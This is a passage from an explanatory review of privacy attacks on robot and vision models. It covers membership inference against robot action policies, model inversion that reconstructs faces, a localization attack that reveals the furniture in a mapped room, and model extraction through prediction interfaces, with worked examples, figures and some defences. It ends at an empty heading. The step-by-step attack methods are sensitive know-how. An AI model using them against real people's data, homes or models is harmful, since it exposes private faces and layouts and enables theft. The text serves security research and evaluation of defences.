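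Smoothness identifies training demonstrations almost perfectly on OpenVLA but only weakly on the other two models. On π0-fast, its AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 across the task sets. Smoothness is therefore not a general sign of membership in VLAs. The difference may arise because OpenVLA chooses one action at a time, while the π models plan blocks of actions. Planning in blocks could make their movements smooth whether or not they were trained on the scene, but this is only a guess.

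Averaging action error over a whole demonstration made it an almost perfect test of membership for OpenVLA and π0.5 but left the average AUC for π0-fast unchanged. On each task set, 96 to 99 of the 100 member demonstrations scored above every non-member, and the rest scored below almost all non-members. So a high score was very good evidence of membership, but a low score didn't rule it out.

### Who could carry out the attack

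Even the black-box tests require the recorded camera images and a way to feed them to the model, and measuring action error also requires the recorded actions. A laboratory that suspects a company of using its demonstrations without permission would have all of this, but someone whose home robot uploaded its recordings probably would not, unless they could obtain copies.

The instruction also matters. With a generic prompt, such as asking what action the robot should take, the confidence test was close to guessing on OpenVLA, and the training-loss test's AUC on π0.5 fell to about 0.51. Peng and colleagues did not report results for the action-error test with a generic prompt, so it isn't clear whether it would also fail.

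Their results also apply only to fine-tuning on a small collection. Developers usually train a VLA on a very large mixture of robot data before fine-tuning it. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, cites Open X-Embodiment, which combines demonstrations from many institutions and types of robot. Training may use each demonstration in such a mixture only a few times, in which case the model would probably memorize it less exactly. Testing this would require training on that scale, which Peng and colleagues considered too expensive.

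The near-perfect results for whole demonstrations are also less precise than they look, because the tests used only 100 non-members. A single false alarm would be a false-positive rate of 1%, so the detection rates reported at 0.1% are detection rates with no false alarms. Zero false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, most demonstrations flagged as members would be non-members if members were rare. The single-step tests have 10,000 non-members, but these come from only about 200 demonstrations per task set, so they are far from independent.

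### Partial confirmation on a real arm

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment exactly. The closest independent evidence comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They recorded 130 demonstrations of moving a cup with a real robot arm. In 30 of these, the demonstrator released the cup in the wrong place. They then trained some policies on all 130 demonstrations and, for comparison, others without those 30.

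Their membership test used the policy's average training loss on each demonstration, so the auditor needed more access than someone who sees only finished actions. The test compared the 30 bad demonstrations with 10 that no policy had trained on. Its AUC was 1.000 for π0.5 and for ACT, a smaller policy that predicts blocks of actions. It was 0.780 for Diffusion Policy, which generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

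The average AUC was 0.639 for the control ACT policies, even though they were trained without the 30 demonstrations and so had no membership to detect. Li and colleagues calculated that with only 40 demonstrations, chance alone could produce an AUC anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. The two scores of 1.000 are far above that range, but 0.780 is only just above it. The study therefore supports the claim that policies trained on small collections can reveal individual demonstrations, at least to someone who can measure the loss, but the size of the leak in Diffusion Policy remains uncertain.

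### Watching the robot

A bystander has a harder task than the attacker in these experiments, because a bystander can only estimate the robot's movements and has little control over its camera images. Peng and colleagues gave the model the recorded image at every step, regardless of the action it had chosen at the previous step. A moving robot's next image depends on where its last action left it, so small deviations can carry it away from the recorded path.

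Even so, some policies copy their training movements closely enough to make this a practical concern. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position. They compared the robot's path with the recorded ones using this score:

*S* = 1 − (distance to the closest recorded path) / (distance between the closest and second-closest recorded paths)

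If two neighbouring recorded paths are 5 centimetres apart, a movement that passes 0.5 centimetres from one of them scores 0.9, a movement halfway between them scores 0.5, and an exact copy of either scores 1. The policy's scores stayed close to 1. When the researchers put the cup between the training positions, the arm followed one of the four nearest demonstrations rather than blending them. Even when they replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a movement close to a training movement.

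Someone who knew how a demonstrator moved might recognise that movement in such a robot without having any of the original images. The experiment doesn't show how reliable this would be, because He and colleagues studied memorisation and didn't compare members of the training set with non-members. Two people reaching for the same cup may move alike, so a match might not identify the demonstrator. The researchers also expect that policies trained on much larger collections may copy less.

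Li and colleagues come closer to measuring what a robot's actions reveal about its training demonstrations. The π0.5 policy trained on the bad demonstrations released the cup at an average joint angle of 11.3 degrees, compared with 15.1 for the policy trained without them. Each varied by about 1.5 degrees from trial to trial. This angle alone separated the two policies' trials with an AUC of 0.958. Li and colleagues call this a "conduct signal, not membership inference", because it reveals a habit taught by 30 demonstrations together and can't show whether any particular one was in the training set. They also had both policies to compare and read the angle from the arm's own joint records, whereas a bystander would usually have only a video of one robot.

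A realistic observer might therefore recognise an unusual technique, such as one worker's way of turning a part, and suspect that the company had trained the robot on it. None of these experiments shows that an observer can identify an ordinary demonstration just by watching the robot.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose actions that earn a high reward, which puts less pressure on it to copy the recorded actions, so the leak should be weaker. Some evidence supports this. *TrajDeleter* (2024) studies offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from recorded trajectories and their rewards. Its experiments found very little difference in loss between trajectories in the training set and those outside it. Instead of loss, its auditing method compares the agent's estimates of expected total reward for the states and actions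 in a trajectory with those of shadow agents trained on the same trajectory.

Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported that an attacker could infer which trajectories a policy was trained on from actions alone. Their attacker starts the trained policy from the same state as a candidate trajectory, records its actions, and gives both action sequences to a classifier trained on shadow policies. In three simulated walking and running tasks, accuracy exceeded 84% for single trajectories and 97% for groups. Shuffling the steps in the classifier's training data reduced accuracy, so the attack relies partly on the order of the actions.

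The training method may explain some of the difference from *TrajDeleter*. The policies that Gomrokchi and colleagues attacked were trained to earn high rewards with actions similar to the recorded ones, so they still partly copy the recordings. The classifier might also have recognised the style of the program that collected the data. If so, its accuracy would overstate how well it identifies single trajectories.

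In online reinforcement learning, the robot gathers its own data as it trains, so there may be no fixed set of recordings to infer. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, therefore looked for traces of the training environment. In one example, an agent learned to walk around obstacles on a simple grid and still took the same detour after the researchers removed them. An observer could have guessed from the detour that something had once stood there.

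### What protection costs in task success

Peng and colleagues tried five changes to OpenVLA on one task set: adding random noise to the actions, rounding them, choosing action tokens partly at random (stochastic decoding), distorting the camera image, and switching off random parts of the network while it runs (dropout). The table compares the two most successful with ordinary training and early stopping.

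| Version of OpenVLA | AUC of action error, one step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, no protection | 0.92–0.93 | About 70% |
| Training stopped after 1,000 steps | 0.80 | 60% |
| Stochastic decoding | 0.85 | 72–74% |
| Dropout | 0.72 | 67% |

Noise and rounding also reduced the leak, but sharply reduced task success. The small differences that identify a training demonstration are about the same size as the differences between a good grasp and a miss. Dropout had the best result, although stronger dropout also harmed performance. Stochastic decoding does not seem to have reduced task success, and its slightly higher success rate is probably due to chance.

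These figures are for an attacker who tests one step and doesn't try to get around the protection. An attacker who can repeat a query could average the answers, and 100 repetitions would cut the effect of independent random noise to a tenth. Averaging over the steps of a demonstration would help in much the same way, so an attack with an AUC of 0.72 on one step may have a much higher AUC on a demonstration with a hundred steps.

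Correcting a policy after training can change how a robot behaves without hiding which demonstrations it was trained on. Li and colleagues edited their π0.5 policy so that it would stop imitating the 30 bad demonstrations. Successful trials rose from 2 to 17 out of 20, and the release angle became a poor indicator of membership, with an AUC of 0.634. The loss test still separated members from non-members perfectly. When they instead trained an ACT policy to do badly on those demonstrations, the test's AUC eventually fell to 0.533, but the policy completed only 7 of 20 trials. The same procedure on two other copies of the ACT policy left AUCs of 0.913 and 0.863. If a demonstrator asks a company to delete her recordings, the company can't prove it has removed their influence just by showing that the robot no longer moves like her.

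## Reconstructing training images and mapped places

A membership test starts from a record the attacker already has, whereas in a reconstruction attack the attacker tries to produce the record. For example, a stranger with access to a home robot's face-recognition model might try to find out what the residents look like. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. In principle, an attacker with a perfect membership test could try every possible picture, but there are about 10^7,400 possible colour pictures of even 32 by 32 pixels, so a practical search needs some signal that one guess is better than another.

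Attacks also differ in whose data they recover. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) covers systems that return an explanation with each answer, such as a map of the pixels that influenced the answer. Some attacks on these systems reconstruct the input a user has just submitted instead of a training record. On a robot, that input would be the current camera frame, which can leak even if the model has memorized none of its training data.

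### Searching for a picture with a high score

Model inversion means reconstructing features of training data from a model's outputs or weights. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack that uses the confidence scores a model returns with its predictions. Given only a person's name and access to a face-recognition model, the attack could recover a recognizable picture of that person's face.

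The attacker picks a name, starts from an arbitrary picture and keeps changing the pixels to raise the model's score for that name. If *f* is the model, *x* the picture and *y* the name, the search looks for the picture with the lowest loss:

min over *x* of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)

Training minimizes the same loss, but by changing the weights rather than the pictures. Suppose the starting picture gets a score of 0.02 for "Anna". If darkening the pixels around the eyes raises the score to 0.03, the attacker keeps that change and looks for another.

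Researchers disagree about how much access to the model this requires. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes the 2015 face attack as black-box, while Wen and colleagues say it needs the model's weights, because attackers usually work out which pixels to change by calculating backwards through the network. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the same information by altering one pixel at a time. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, that takes about 10,000 queries per search step.

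Fredrikson and colleagues also tested returning only rounded scores, and concluded that a model's owner could avoid such attacks with almost no loss of usefulness. Later attacks have weakened that conclusion. *Robust Privacy* cites an attack by Kahla and colleagues that needs only labels and guides its search with the same kind of small changes used in label-only membership tests.

Jia and co-authors report in *The secret revealer* that earlier attempts to invert neural networks had produced no convincing results, even for simple networks. One difficulty is that a high score doesn't guarantee a meaningful picture. Wen and colleagues show pictures that look like random noise but score above 0.9.

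Newer attacks therefore search only among realistic pictures. The attacker first obtains a generator, a network trained on public photographs that turns a list of numbers *w* into a picture *G*(*w*). The attacker then changes the numbers instead of the pixels. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the search as

*w*\* = argmin over *w* of [−log *P*(*y* | *G*(*w*)) + λ *L*_prior(*w*)]

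The first term is small when the target model gives the picture a high score for the chosen person. The second is small when the picture resembles the public photographs, and λ sets the weight of this second term. If λ is 1, a natural-looking face with a score of 0.60 and a prior loss of 0.1 has a total of 0.61, while a distorted face with a score of 0.90 and a prior loss of 0.8 has a total of 0.91. The search would select the natural-looking face despite its lower score.

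### A typical picture of a class and a training image

A picture that gets a high score for a class is not necessarily from the training set. If a model has learned to recognise Anna from 50 photographs, the search favours features that help to identify her in all of them, such as the shape of her face, and is unlikely to reproduce the kitchen behind her in one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the current aim of inversion as generating images that resemble a class identity, whereas early attacks tried to reconstruct individual training examples.

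How much a typical picture of a class reveals therefore depends on what the class contains. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a typical picture can show what that person looks like. A robot's detector usually has classes such as "pedestrian", "door" and "cup", which combine thousands of examples, so a typical picture of a pedestrian doesn't show any particular person. The risk is greater if a household robot learns to recognise individual residents or possessions.

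Wen and colleagues compared ten reconstruction attacks, and none recovered a training set exactly. One of their measures, coverage, is the share of training pictures that are the closest match in their class to at least one reconstructed picture. For one generator-based attack on a face model, coverage fell from 61% with 2,000 training pictures to 32% with 20,000. The model also memorized individual pictures less with the larger training set. Leaving a picture out of training reduced the model's chance of labeling it correctly by an average of 98 percentage points with 2,000 pictures and 30 points with 20,000. Wen and colleagues conclude that current attacks mostly capture general information about the training set.

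Attackers can reconstruct individual pictures more closely if they can observe training. In federated learning, several devices train a shared model by sending gradients, the calculated changes to its weights, instead of their pictures. One attack in the comparison starts with a made-up picture and adjusts it until its gradient nearly matches that of the real picture. A fleet of robots that learns this way could expose recent recordings to anyone who can read the gradients. Someone who sees only the finished model's labels and scores could not use this method.

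### How many reconstructions resemble the person

Researchers usually evaluate model inversion attacks with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target model. An attack counts as successful if this classifier assigns the reconstructed face to the intended person. Several recent attacks succeed more than 90% of the time by this measure.

Ho and colleagues re-evaluated 27 combinations of attack, model and data using Gemini 2.0, a Google model that accepts images and text, instead of the usual measure. They gave Gemini each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the person and asked whether all of them showed the same individual. In one test on a face model, the success rate was 91% by the usual measure, but Gemini accepted only 28% of the reconstructions. The success rate measured with Gemini was below 80% in all 27 cases. Gemini accepted 94% of genuine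 photographs of the right person and only 4% of photographs of someone else, so its errors are too small to explain the gap.

The second classifier appears to make some of the same errors as the target model. When Ho and colleagues gave it reconstructions that did not resemble the intended person, it accepted 89% of them, compared with under 1% of photographs of strangers. The search had found patterns that both classifiers match to the intended person but that do not look like that person.

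The results also depend heavily on the attacker's public photographs. With a generator trained on ordinary face photographs, one attack had a success rate of 34% when judged using Gemini. With a generator trained on faces from artworks, the rate fell to under 2%, although it was still 73% by the usual measure. The generator supplies much of the detail in a reconstructed face, so much of a convincing picture may not come from the private data.

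Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, argue that standard tests instead understate the leak. Many defences work by disrupting the attack's search, and researchers often test them without adapting the attack's settings. Smith and colleagues changed the loss and made the initial steps of the search ten times larger. On one set of celebrity faces, measured success rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against one defence, from 40.1% to 87.3% against another, and from 82.3% to 96.9% against a model with no defence.

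These figures also come from classifiers, so the criticism by Ho and colleagues applies to them. Smith and colleagues partly address it with an evaluator trained to rely more on visible facial features. For one model, this evaluator recognised the intended person in 90% of the reconstructions, compared with 43% for the standard evaluator on the same pictures. It remains uncertain how many a human viewer would recognise, but a low success rate for an unadapted attack is poor evidence that a defence works.

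The most successful attacks require a lot of access. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the attacker has the model's weights, a large collection of similar pictures and a generator. A robot's owner might be able to extract the weights, but a subscriber to its message bus normally can't. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that need less access. An attacker with confidence scores can run a genetic search over generated faces, and one with only labels can train a substitute model and invert it. The same paper reports that storing weights as 8-bit integers, which is common on small devices, blocked the gradients that one attack needed, though this may mean only that the attack needs adapting.

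Smith and colleagues also found that models harder to fool with altered pictures generally leaked more. They attribute this to these models' reliance on features people can see, such as the geometry of a face, which also make a reconstruction recognizable. The evidence is a correlation across one kind of model, but a similar conflict between robustness and privacy appears in localization.

### A map as private data

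Some robots send pictures to a remote server to find out where they are. Panek, Beliansky and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation*, give the example of a cleaning robot that lacks the computing power to localize itself reliably. The server stores a map made from earlier pictures of the home, compares each new picture with it and returns the camera's pose. The map is comparable to training data because it is a private record the service uses to produce its answers.

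Chelani, Sattler and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Representations are not Enough*, showed that the camera poses a localization service returns can alone reveal what is in the mapped place. An attacker who has never seen the room and cannot read the map sends the service many pictures of a common object, such as a chair, taken somewhere else. If the room contains a similar chair, the service may match the pictures to it and return poses arranged around it.

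A single pose is weak evidence, because the service can also return one for an object that isn't in the room. The attacker therefore photographs the object from many sides and builds a 3D model of it, which gives the camera's position relative to the object in each picture. The service returns a second set of camera positions, measured relative to the room. If the service has matched the pictures to one similar object, a single shift and rotation should line up most of the positions in the two sets.

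To find that shift and rotation, the attacker tries the one suggested by each picture in turn and counts how many other pictures agree with it. Here is an example on a flat floor, in metres, with no rotation:

| Picture | Camera position, with the chair at (0, 0) | Position returned by the service | Position predicted by the first picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (7, 3) | (7, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (5.1, 5) | (5, 5) |
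| 3 | (−2, 0) | (3, 2.9) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | (0, −2) | (9, 9) | (5, 1) |

Picture 1 gives a shift of (5, 3). The shifts from pictures 2 and 3 are within 10 centimetres of that, but picture 4 gives (9, 11), almost nine metres away. The attacker keeps the shift that the most pictures agree on, averages it over those three pictures, and concludes that a chair stands near (5, 3). In a real room, the camera's direction has to agree as well.

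The share of pictures that agree, here 75%, also helps the attacker judge whether the object is present. Chelani and colleagues' attacker learns typical shares from places whose contents are known. If a chair usually produces 60% agreement when present and 20% when absent, 75% suggests that it is present. If none of the known places contains the object, the attacker treats any share above the typical value for absence as a sign that the object is present.

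### The IKEA experiment

Chelani and colleagues photographed seven furnished display rooms in an IKEA shop, taking between 1,000 and 2,500 pictures of each to make the maps. In another part of the shop, they then photographed copies of 38 products from those rooms, taking 100 to 200 pictures of each. Many of the copies were a different colour or size. When testing each room, they learned the typical shares from the other six.

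For most rooms, about 40% of the objects the attack reported were actually present (precision), and it found about 60% of the objects in the room (recall). In a room with five of the 38 objects, it would find three, miss two and wrongly report about four others. Random guessing had an average precision of 19%, so the attack gives useful evidence about a room's contents.

Precision varied widely between rooms, from 0.23 to 0.75, with the most robust matching method and a tolerance of half a metre and 30 degrees. The attack did worse in complex rooms full of similar-looking objects, such as an open-plan kitchen. Plain surfaces also caused errors because they have few details to match. In one case, the attack placed a wooden lamp far from its real position, probably because the service had matched it to other wooden objects.

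Chelani and colleagues judged the placement of objects only by eye, and sometimes adjusted the tolerances for an object, so there is no error rate for placement. They reasonably point out, though, that an oven placed slightly too far along a wall still gives an attacker a good idea of the layout. The test for presence could also miss an object that was placed well, as it did with one sofa that ended up close to its real position.

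The shop experiment favoured the attacker, who had pictures of the same products and could learn from similar rooms. In a further test, the researchers queried the map of an unrelated office with pictures of five ordinary office objects, including a door, a whiteboard and a desk. They could still place these objects close to similar ones in that office, despite differences in shape and appearance. They did not report how reliably the attack could detect such objects in an office whose contents were unknown.

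The reconstructed chair gets its appearance from the attacker's own photographs and its position from the private map, so the result is neither a typical picture nor a training image. The attack doesn't reveal the chair's fabric or the book lying on the seat. The position may be more useful anyway to someone planning a burglary or trying to learn how a factory has arranged its machines.

### Whether robustness causes the leak

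Chelani and colleagues argue that this leak follows from what a localization service is designed to do. A robot has to find its position even after the light changes, someone moves a cushion, or a chair gets a new cover. A method that tolerates these changes will often tolerate the differences between two similar chairs. It then returns a pose that fits the chair in the map, so the attacker learns where that chair is.

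Their experiment partly supports this argument. The table shows their results, averaged over the seven rooms, with a tolerance of half a metre and 30 degrees. SuperPoint, R2D2 and SIFT are methods for describing small details in a picture, and SuperGlue is a neural network that matches them.

| Matching method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint with SuperGlue (most robust) | 0.41 | 0.61 |
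| R2D2 with simple matching | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| SIFT with simple matching (least robust) | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The least robust method leaked the least. At a stricter tolerance of 25 centimetres and 10 degrees, its average precision was 0.21, barely better than guessing. However, R2D2 had slightly higher precision at that tolerance than the more robust SuperPoint with SuperGlue, so greater robustness did not always mean a larger leak. Seven rooms are also too few to establish a precise relationship between robustness and leakage.

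The argument may fail if a service can tolerate a new chair cover but still detect that the rest of the room is missing. It could then reject pictures taken elsewhere, and the attacker would receive no poses. Chelani and colleagues tested a simple version of this defence, which counts how many objects in the map contribute a substantial number of matched points. An attacker's close-up of a chair should match one object, while a genuine picture should match several.

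They tried this with three objects and three rooms from RIO10, a collection of indoor scenes for testing localization, and found it difficult to set a threshold. A picture of a monitor often includes part of the desk, and a picture of a sofa includes its cushions, so the attacker's pictures can match several objects. A genuine picture may show only a single object or a small part of the room, so a threshold strict enough to reject most of the attacker's pictures would also reject genuine ones, and a robot facing a cupboard could lose track of its position. The service would also have to know which objects are in the room, which creates another record that an intruder could steal.

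Requiring more exact matches didn't help either. The service normally accepted a match if the predicted and actual positions in the picture were within 12 pixels of each other. Chelani and colleagues reduced this limit to 5, 2 and 1 pixels, and the attacker's placements stayed about as good or improved. They tested only three cases and judged them by eye. These experiments show that two simple defences are inadequate, but they don't rule out a better way to recognise foreign pictures.

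### Protecting the map and the picture

Most research on private localization addresses a different problem, in which someone breaks into the server or intercepts the pictures sent to it. A conventional map is a cloud of 3D points, each stored with a list of numbers, called a descriptor, that summarizes its appearance. Someone who obtains the map can often see the layout of the room in the points and can use the descriptors to reconstruct detailed pictures.

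Speciale, Schönberger and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Preserving Image-Based Localization*, replaced every point with a line that passes through it in a random direction, then deleted the point. If *X* is the point and *v* the direction, the map stores *v* and the cross product

*w* = *X* × *v*

Every point on the line gives the same *w*, so these numbers do not identify the original point. For example, a vertical line through (2, 1, 0) also passes through (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −3). The server can still estimate a pose, because the line through the correct point must cross the ray from the camera. Each match now provides one constraint instead of two, so the server needs at least six matches instead of three to calculate the six numbers in a pose.

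In 15 indoor and outdoor scenes, the line maps were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones and took longer to use. When the direction of gravity was known, each trial solution took 5.3 milliseconds instead of 3.2, and the server needed an average of 40 trials instead of 15. The server must also keep the same lines permanently, because lines from two versions with different random directions would cross at the hidden points. According to Panek and colleagues, later research found that an intruder can recover the original points from essentially all existing maps of this kind using information about which points are neighbours. The descriptors can supply that information.

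Panek and colleagues instead replace photographs with simpler pictures, such as outlines of the segments that an image-segmentation model finds. Both the stored pictures and the ones the robot sends can be replaced. In Aachen, the share of daytime pictures localized to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees fell from 85% to 74% with the simpler pictures. Indoors, the server localized 80% of pictures to within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees using outlines, compared with 94% when the researchers removed only sensitive objects such as people and screens. The best earlier privacy-preserving method in their comparison localized 47%.

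These methods can hide faces, documents and textures from someone who reads the stored data, but the service still has to return accurate poses. Speciale and colleagues recognised that a successful match reveals the hidden points in view, and considered this acceptable because only objects visible in the submitted picture are exposed. That reasoning works if the sender is already in the room, but Chelani and colleagues' attacker submits a picture of a chair taken somewhere else, so the picture can show an object the attacker has never seen in the room.

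Image obfuscation has a similar limitation. Panek and colleagues use a definition of privacy that allows a system to reveal a room's layout and the types of objects in it, as long as details such as book titles stay hidden. The poses leak both the layout and the object types. An attacker could also convert pictures of a chair into outlines before submitting them, which would remove colour and texture and might make two different chairs easier to match. Panek and colleagues measured localization accuracy but didn't test this attack.

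Returning less precise poses is unlikely to be a better remedy, because the attacker can tolerate more error than the robot can. The alignment step discards poses that disagree and averages the rest. Even with a tolerance of two metres and 60 degrees, the attack using SuperPoint and SuperGlue had an average precision of about 0.35. With half a metre of error, an attacker would still know which wall a desk stands against, but a robot could miss a doorway.

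## Copying a model through its answers

The most successful inversion attacks need a model's weights, which a cloud customer can't download, but the customer may be able to build a copy and attack that instead. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used about 41,000 queries to make a close copy of a face-recognition model of 40 people. They then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again. Inverting the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

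Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or exact weights from what its interface or hardware reveals. An attacker who uses only the interface sends inputs, collects the answers and fits a copy to them. The attacker may want to avoid fees, sell a competing product or prepare another attack.

### Equal accuracy, equal answers and equal weights

A copy can match the original's accuracy without giving the same answers. Suppose a model sorts ten pictures into pedestrians and bollards and gets pictures 1 and 2 wrong. A copy that gets only pictures 9 and 10 wrong is also 80% accurate, but the two models disagree on four of the ten pictures. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines fidelity as the share of inputs on which two models agree, so this copy has a fidelity of 60%.

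Copying a model to find a road sign that fools it requires fidelity, because the copy has to make the same mistakes as the original. Someone who wants to sell a copied pedestrian detector needs accuracy instead, and would prefer a copy without the original's mistakes.

Recovering the exact weights is an even stricter goal, and an attacker can't do it from answers alone. In the networks that Jagielski and colleagues studied, if a neuron multiplies its input by 2 and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, changing these numbers to 4 and 1.5 leaves every answer the same. The most an attacker can recover is weights that give the same answer as the original model to every possible input, which the researchers call functional equivalence.

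### Three queries to a simple model

The simplest case is a logistic model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. With two inputs, the score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

Taking the log-odds, the same transformation that the likelihood-ratio attack uses, undoes the conversion:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

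Each answer is now a linear equation, and three well-chosen queries are enough to find the three unknowns.

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Score | Log-odds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | *w*₂ = −1 |

Copying a logistic model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues trained several such models and copied them using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents.

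If the service rounds its scores to one decimal place, the answers become 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and the estimated weights shrink to 0.85 and −0.85. The copy still gives the right labels here because the two errors are equal in size, but in general the errors would differ and some labels would change. The attacker can recover the lost precision with more queries, by raising *x*₁ until the rounded score jumps from 0.7 to 0.8. The jump happens at a true score of 0.75, or log-odds of 1.10, which here means *x*₁ = 1.10, so the weight is 1.10/1.10 = 1. Each extra query can halve the range in which the jump must lie, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold.

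If the service returns only labels, the attacker can find where the label changes, in this case along the line *x*₁ = *x*₂. The attacker then knows that the weights are equal and opposite, but not how large they are, because weights of 5 and −5 would give the same labels. For more complex models, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when they had only labels, and their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

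### Training a substitute

To copy a large network, an attacker usually trains a new network, called a substitute, on the victim's answers instead of solving for the victim's weights. According to *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), the attacker usually can't get the victim's training pictures and sends others instead, with a limited number of queries and typically without knowing the victim's architecture. The substitute learns more from full scores, such as 0.84 for pedestrian and 0.11 for cyclist, than from the label "pedestrian" alone.

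Jagielski and colleagues tried this against an image classifier that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They used its answers to label about 130,000 public pictures, and their best substitute was right 64.5% of the time. That was slightly better than the 62.5% from training on the pictures' public labels, but far below the original classifier's 84.2%.

Substitutes came much closer to the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10's small pictures. A substitute trained with 4,000 queries was 93.3% accurate, compared with 95.8% for the victim, and even 250 queries gave 88%. However, the attacker in this test had all the victim's training pictures and lacked only the labels. An attacker with no suitable pictures can generate artificial ones, but *DivQAT* (2025), which proposes a defence for compressed networks, notes that such attacks need millions of queries.

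Training a substitute is a poor way to copy a model with high fidelity, because the result depends partly on chance. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on the same pictures of clothing, using the same answers from one victim model. Even when the researchers fixed every source of randomness they could control, the networks agreed with each other on only about 93% of new pictures. On random noise, agreement was only 59% to 66%. More queries may reduce the disagreement, but an attacker who trains a substitute can't expect it to reproduce every mistake the victim makes.

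### Copying an object detector

A detector may return a dozen boxes for one street picture, each with a class and a score, so a single query supplies more training material than a query to a classifier, but also more errors. The substitute learns to treat a cyclist as background if the victim misses one, and to detect shadows as objects if the victim draws a box around one.

*MEAOD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an extraction attack designed around these problems. The attacker starts with a large collection of unlabelled pictures and repeatedly sends the victim the ones whose classes or box positions the current substitute is least certain about. These account for 6,000 of the 10,000 queries. The other 4,000 are pictures from web searches for objects that are still rare in the collection, such as traffic cones. The attacker discards boxes with low scores, then runs the substitute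 on each picture at several sizes and adds any missed objects that it finds consistently.

In one of the two tests, the victim detectors were trained on nuImages, a collection of driving images, and the attacker used another, BDD100k. The table gives each detector's mean average precision out of 100, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The attacker knows the victim's architecture in the first two rows (the gray-box setting) but not in the others (black-box).

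| Victim | Substitute | Victim's precision | Substitute's precision | Share of victim's precision | Share with randomly chosen pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 71.9 | 57.9 | 80.5% | 70.2% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 79.4 | 55.4 | 69.7% | 55.3% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 79.4 | 57.6 | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 74.2 | 55.2 | 74.4% | 64.8% |
| Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 61.5 | 52.3 | 85.0% | 67.0% |
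| YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 | 71.9 | 54.3 | 75.5% | 61.1% |

On everyday pictures, the shares ranged from 65% to 81%. Five of the twelve combinations fall below 70%, although Li and colleagues summarise their results as over 70%. Increasing the number of queries to 25,000 brought the share to about 86% at most.

They conclude that good query pictures matter more than knowing the victim's architecture. The table supports this and also suggests that the choice of victim mattered little. The substitutes all scored between 52 and 58, although the victims ranged from 62 to 79, and the highest share came from the weakest victim. Both of the attacker's picture collections have public labels, but the reported comparisons don't include a detector trained on those labels, so it is unclear how much of the substitutes' accuracy came from the victims. The results measure accuracy, so a share of 80% doesn't mean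 that the substitute gives the same answer as the victim 80% of the time.

### Driving models and robot policies

More recent work focuses more on who could copy a robot's model than on how good the copy would be. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims, citing earlier research, that attackers with black-box access can reconstruct the detectors and path planners of self-driving cars. Gupta and Passerone include extraction among eight ways to attack a car's vision system. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) notes that if several vehicles use the same model, an attacker could query it by operating one of them.

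No published experiment appears to have copied a full VLA purely through its answers. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes related work on smaller control policies as still limited. One attack in the survey treats extraction as imitation learning, with the victim model in place of the human demonstrator. The same idea should apply to VLAs, since each answer is a complete action that a substitute model can learn to copy.

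However, copying individual actions may not be enough to copy a skill, because small deviations add up as a robot moves. *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this problem in small VLAs that developers train as faster imitations of large ones. An attacker would therefore need the victim's answers for views away from its usual path, which recordings of its normal work wouldn't contain.

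### Recovering exact weights from queries

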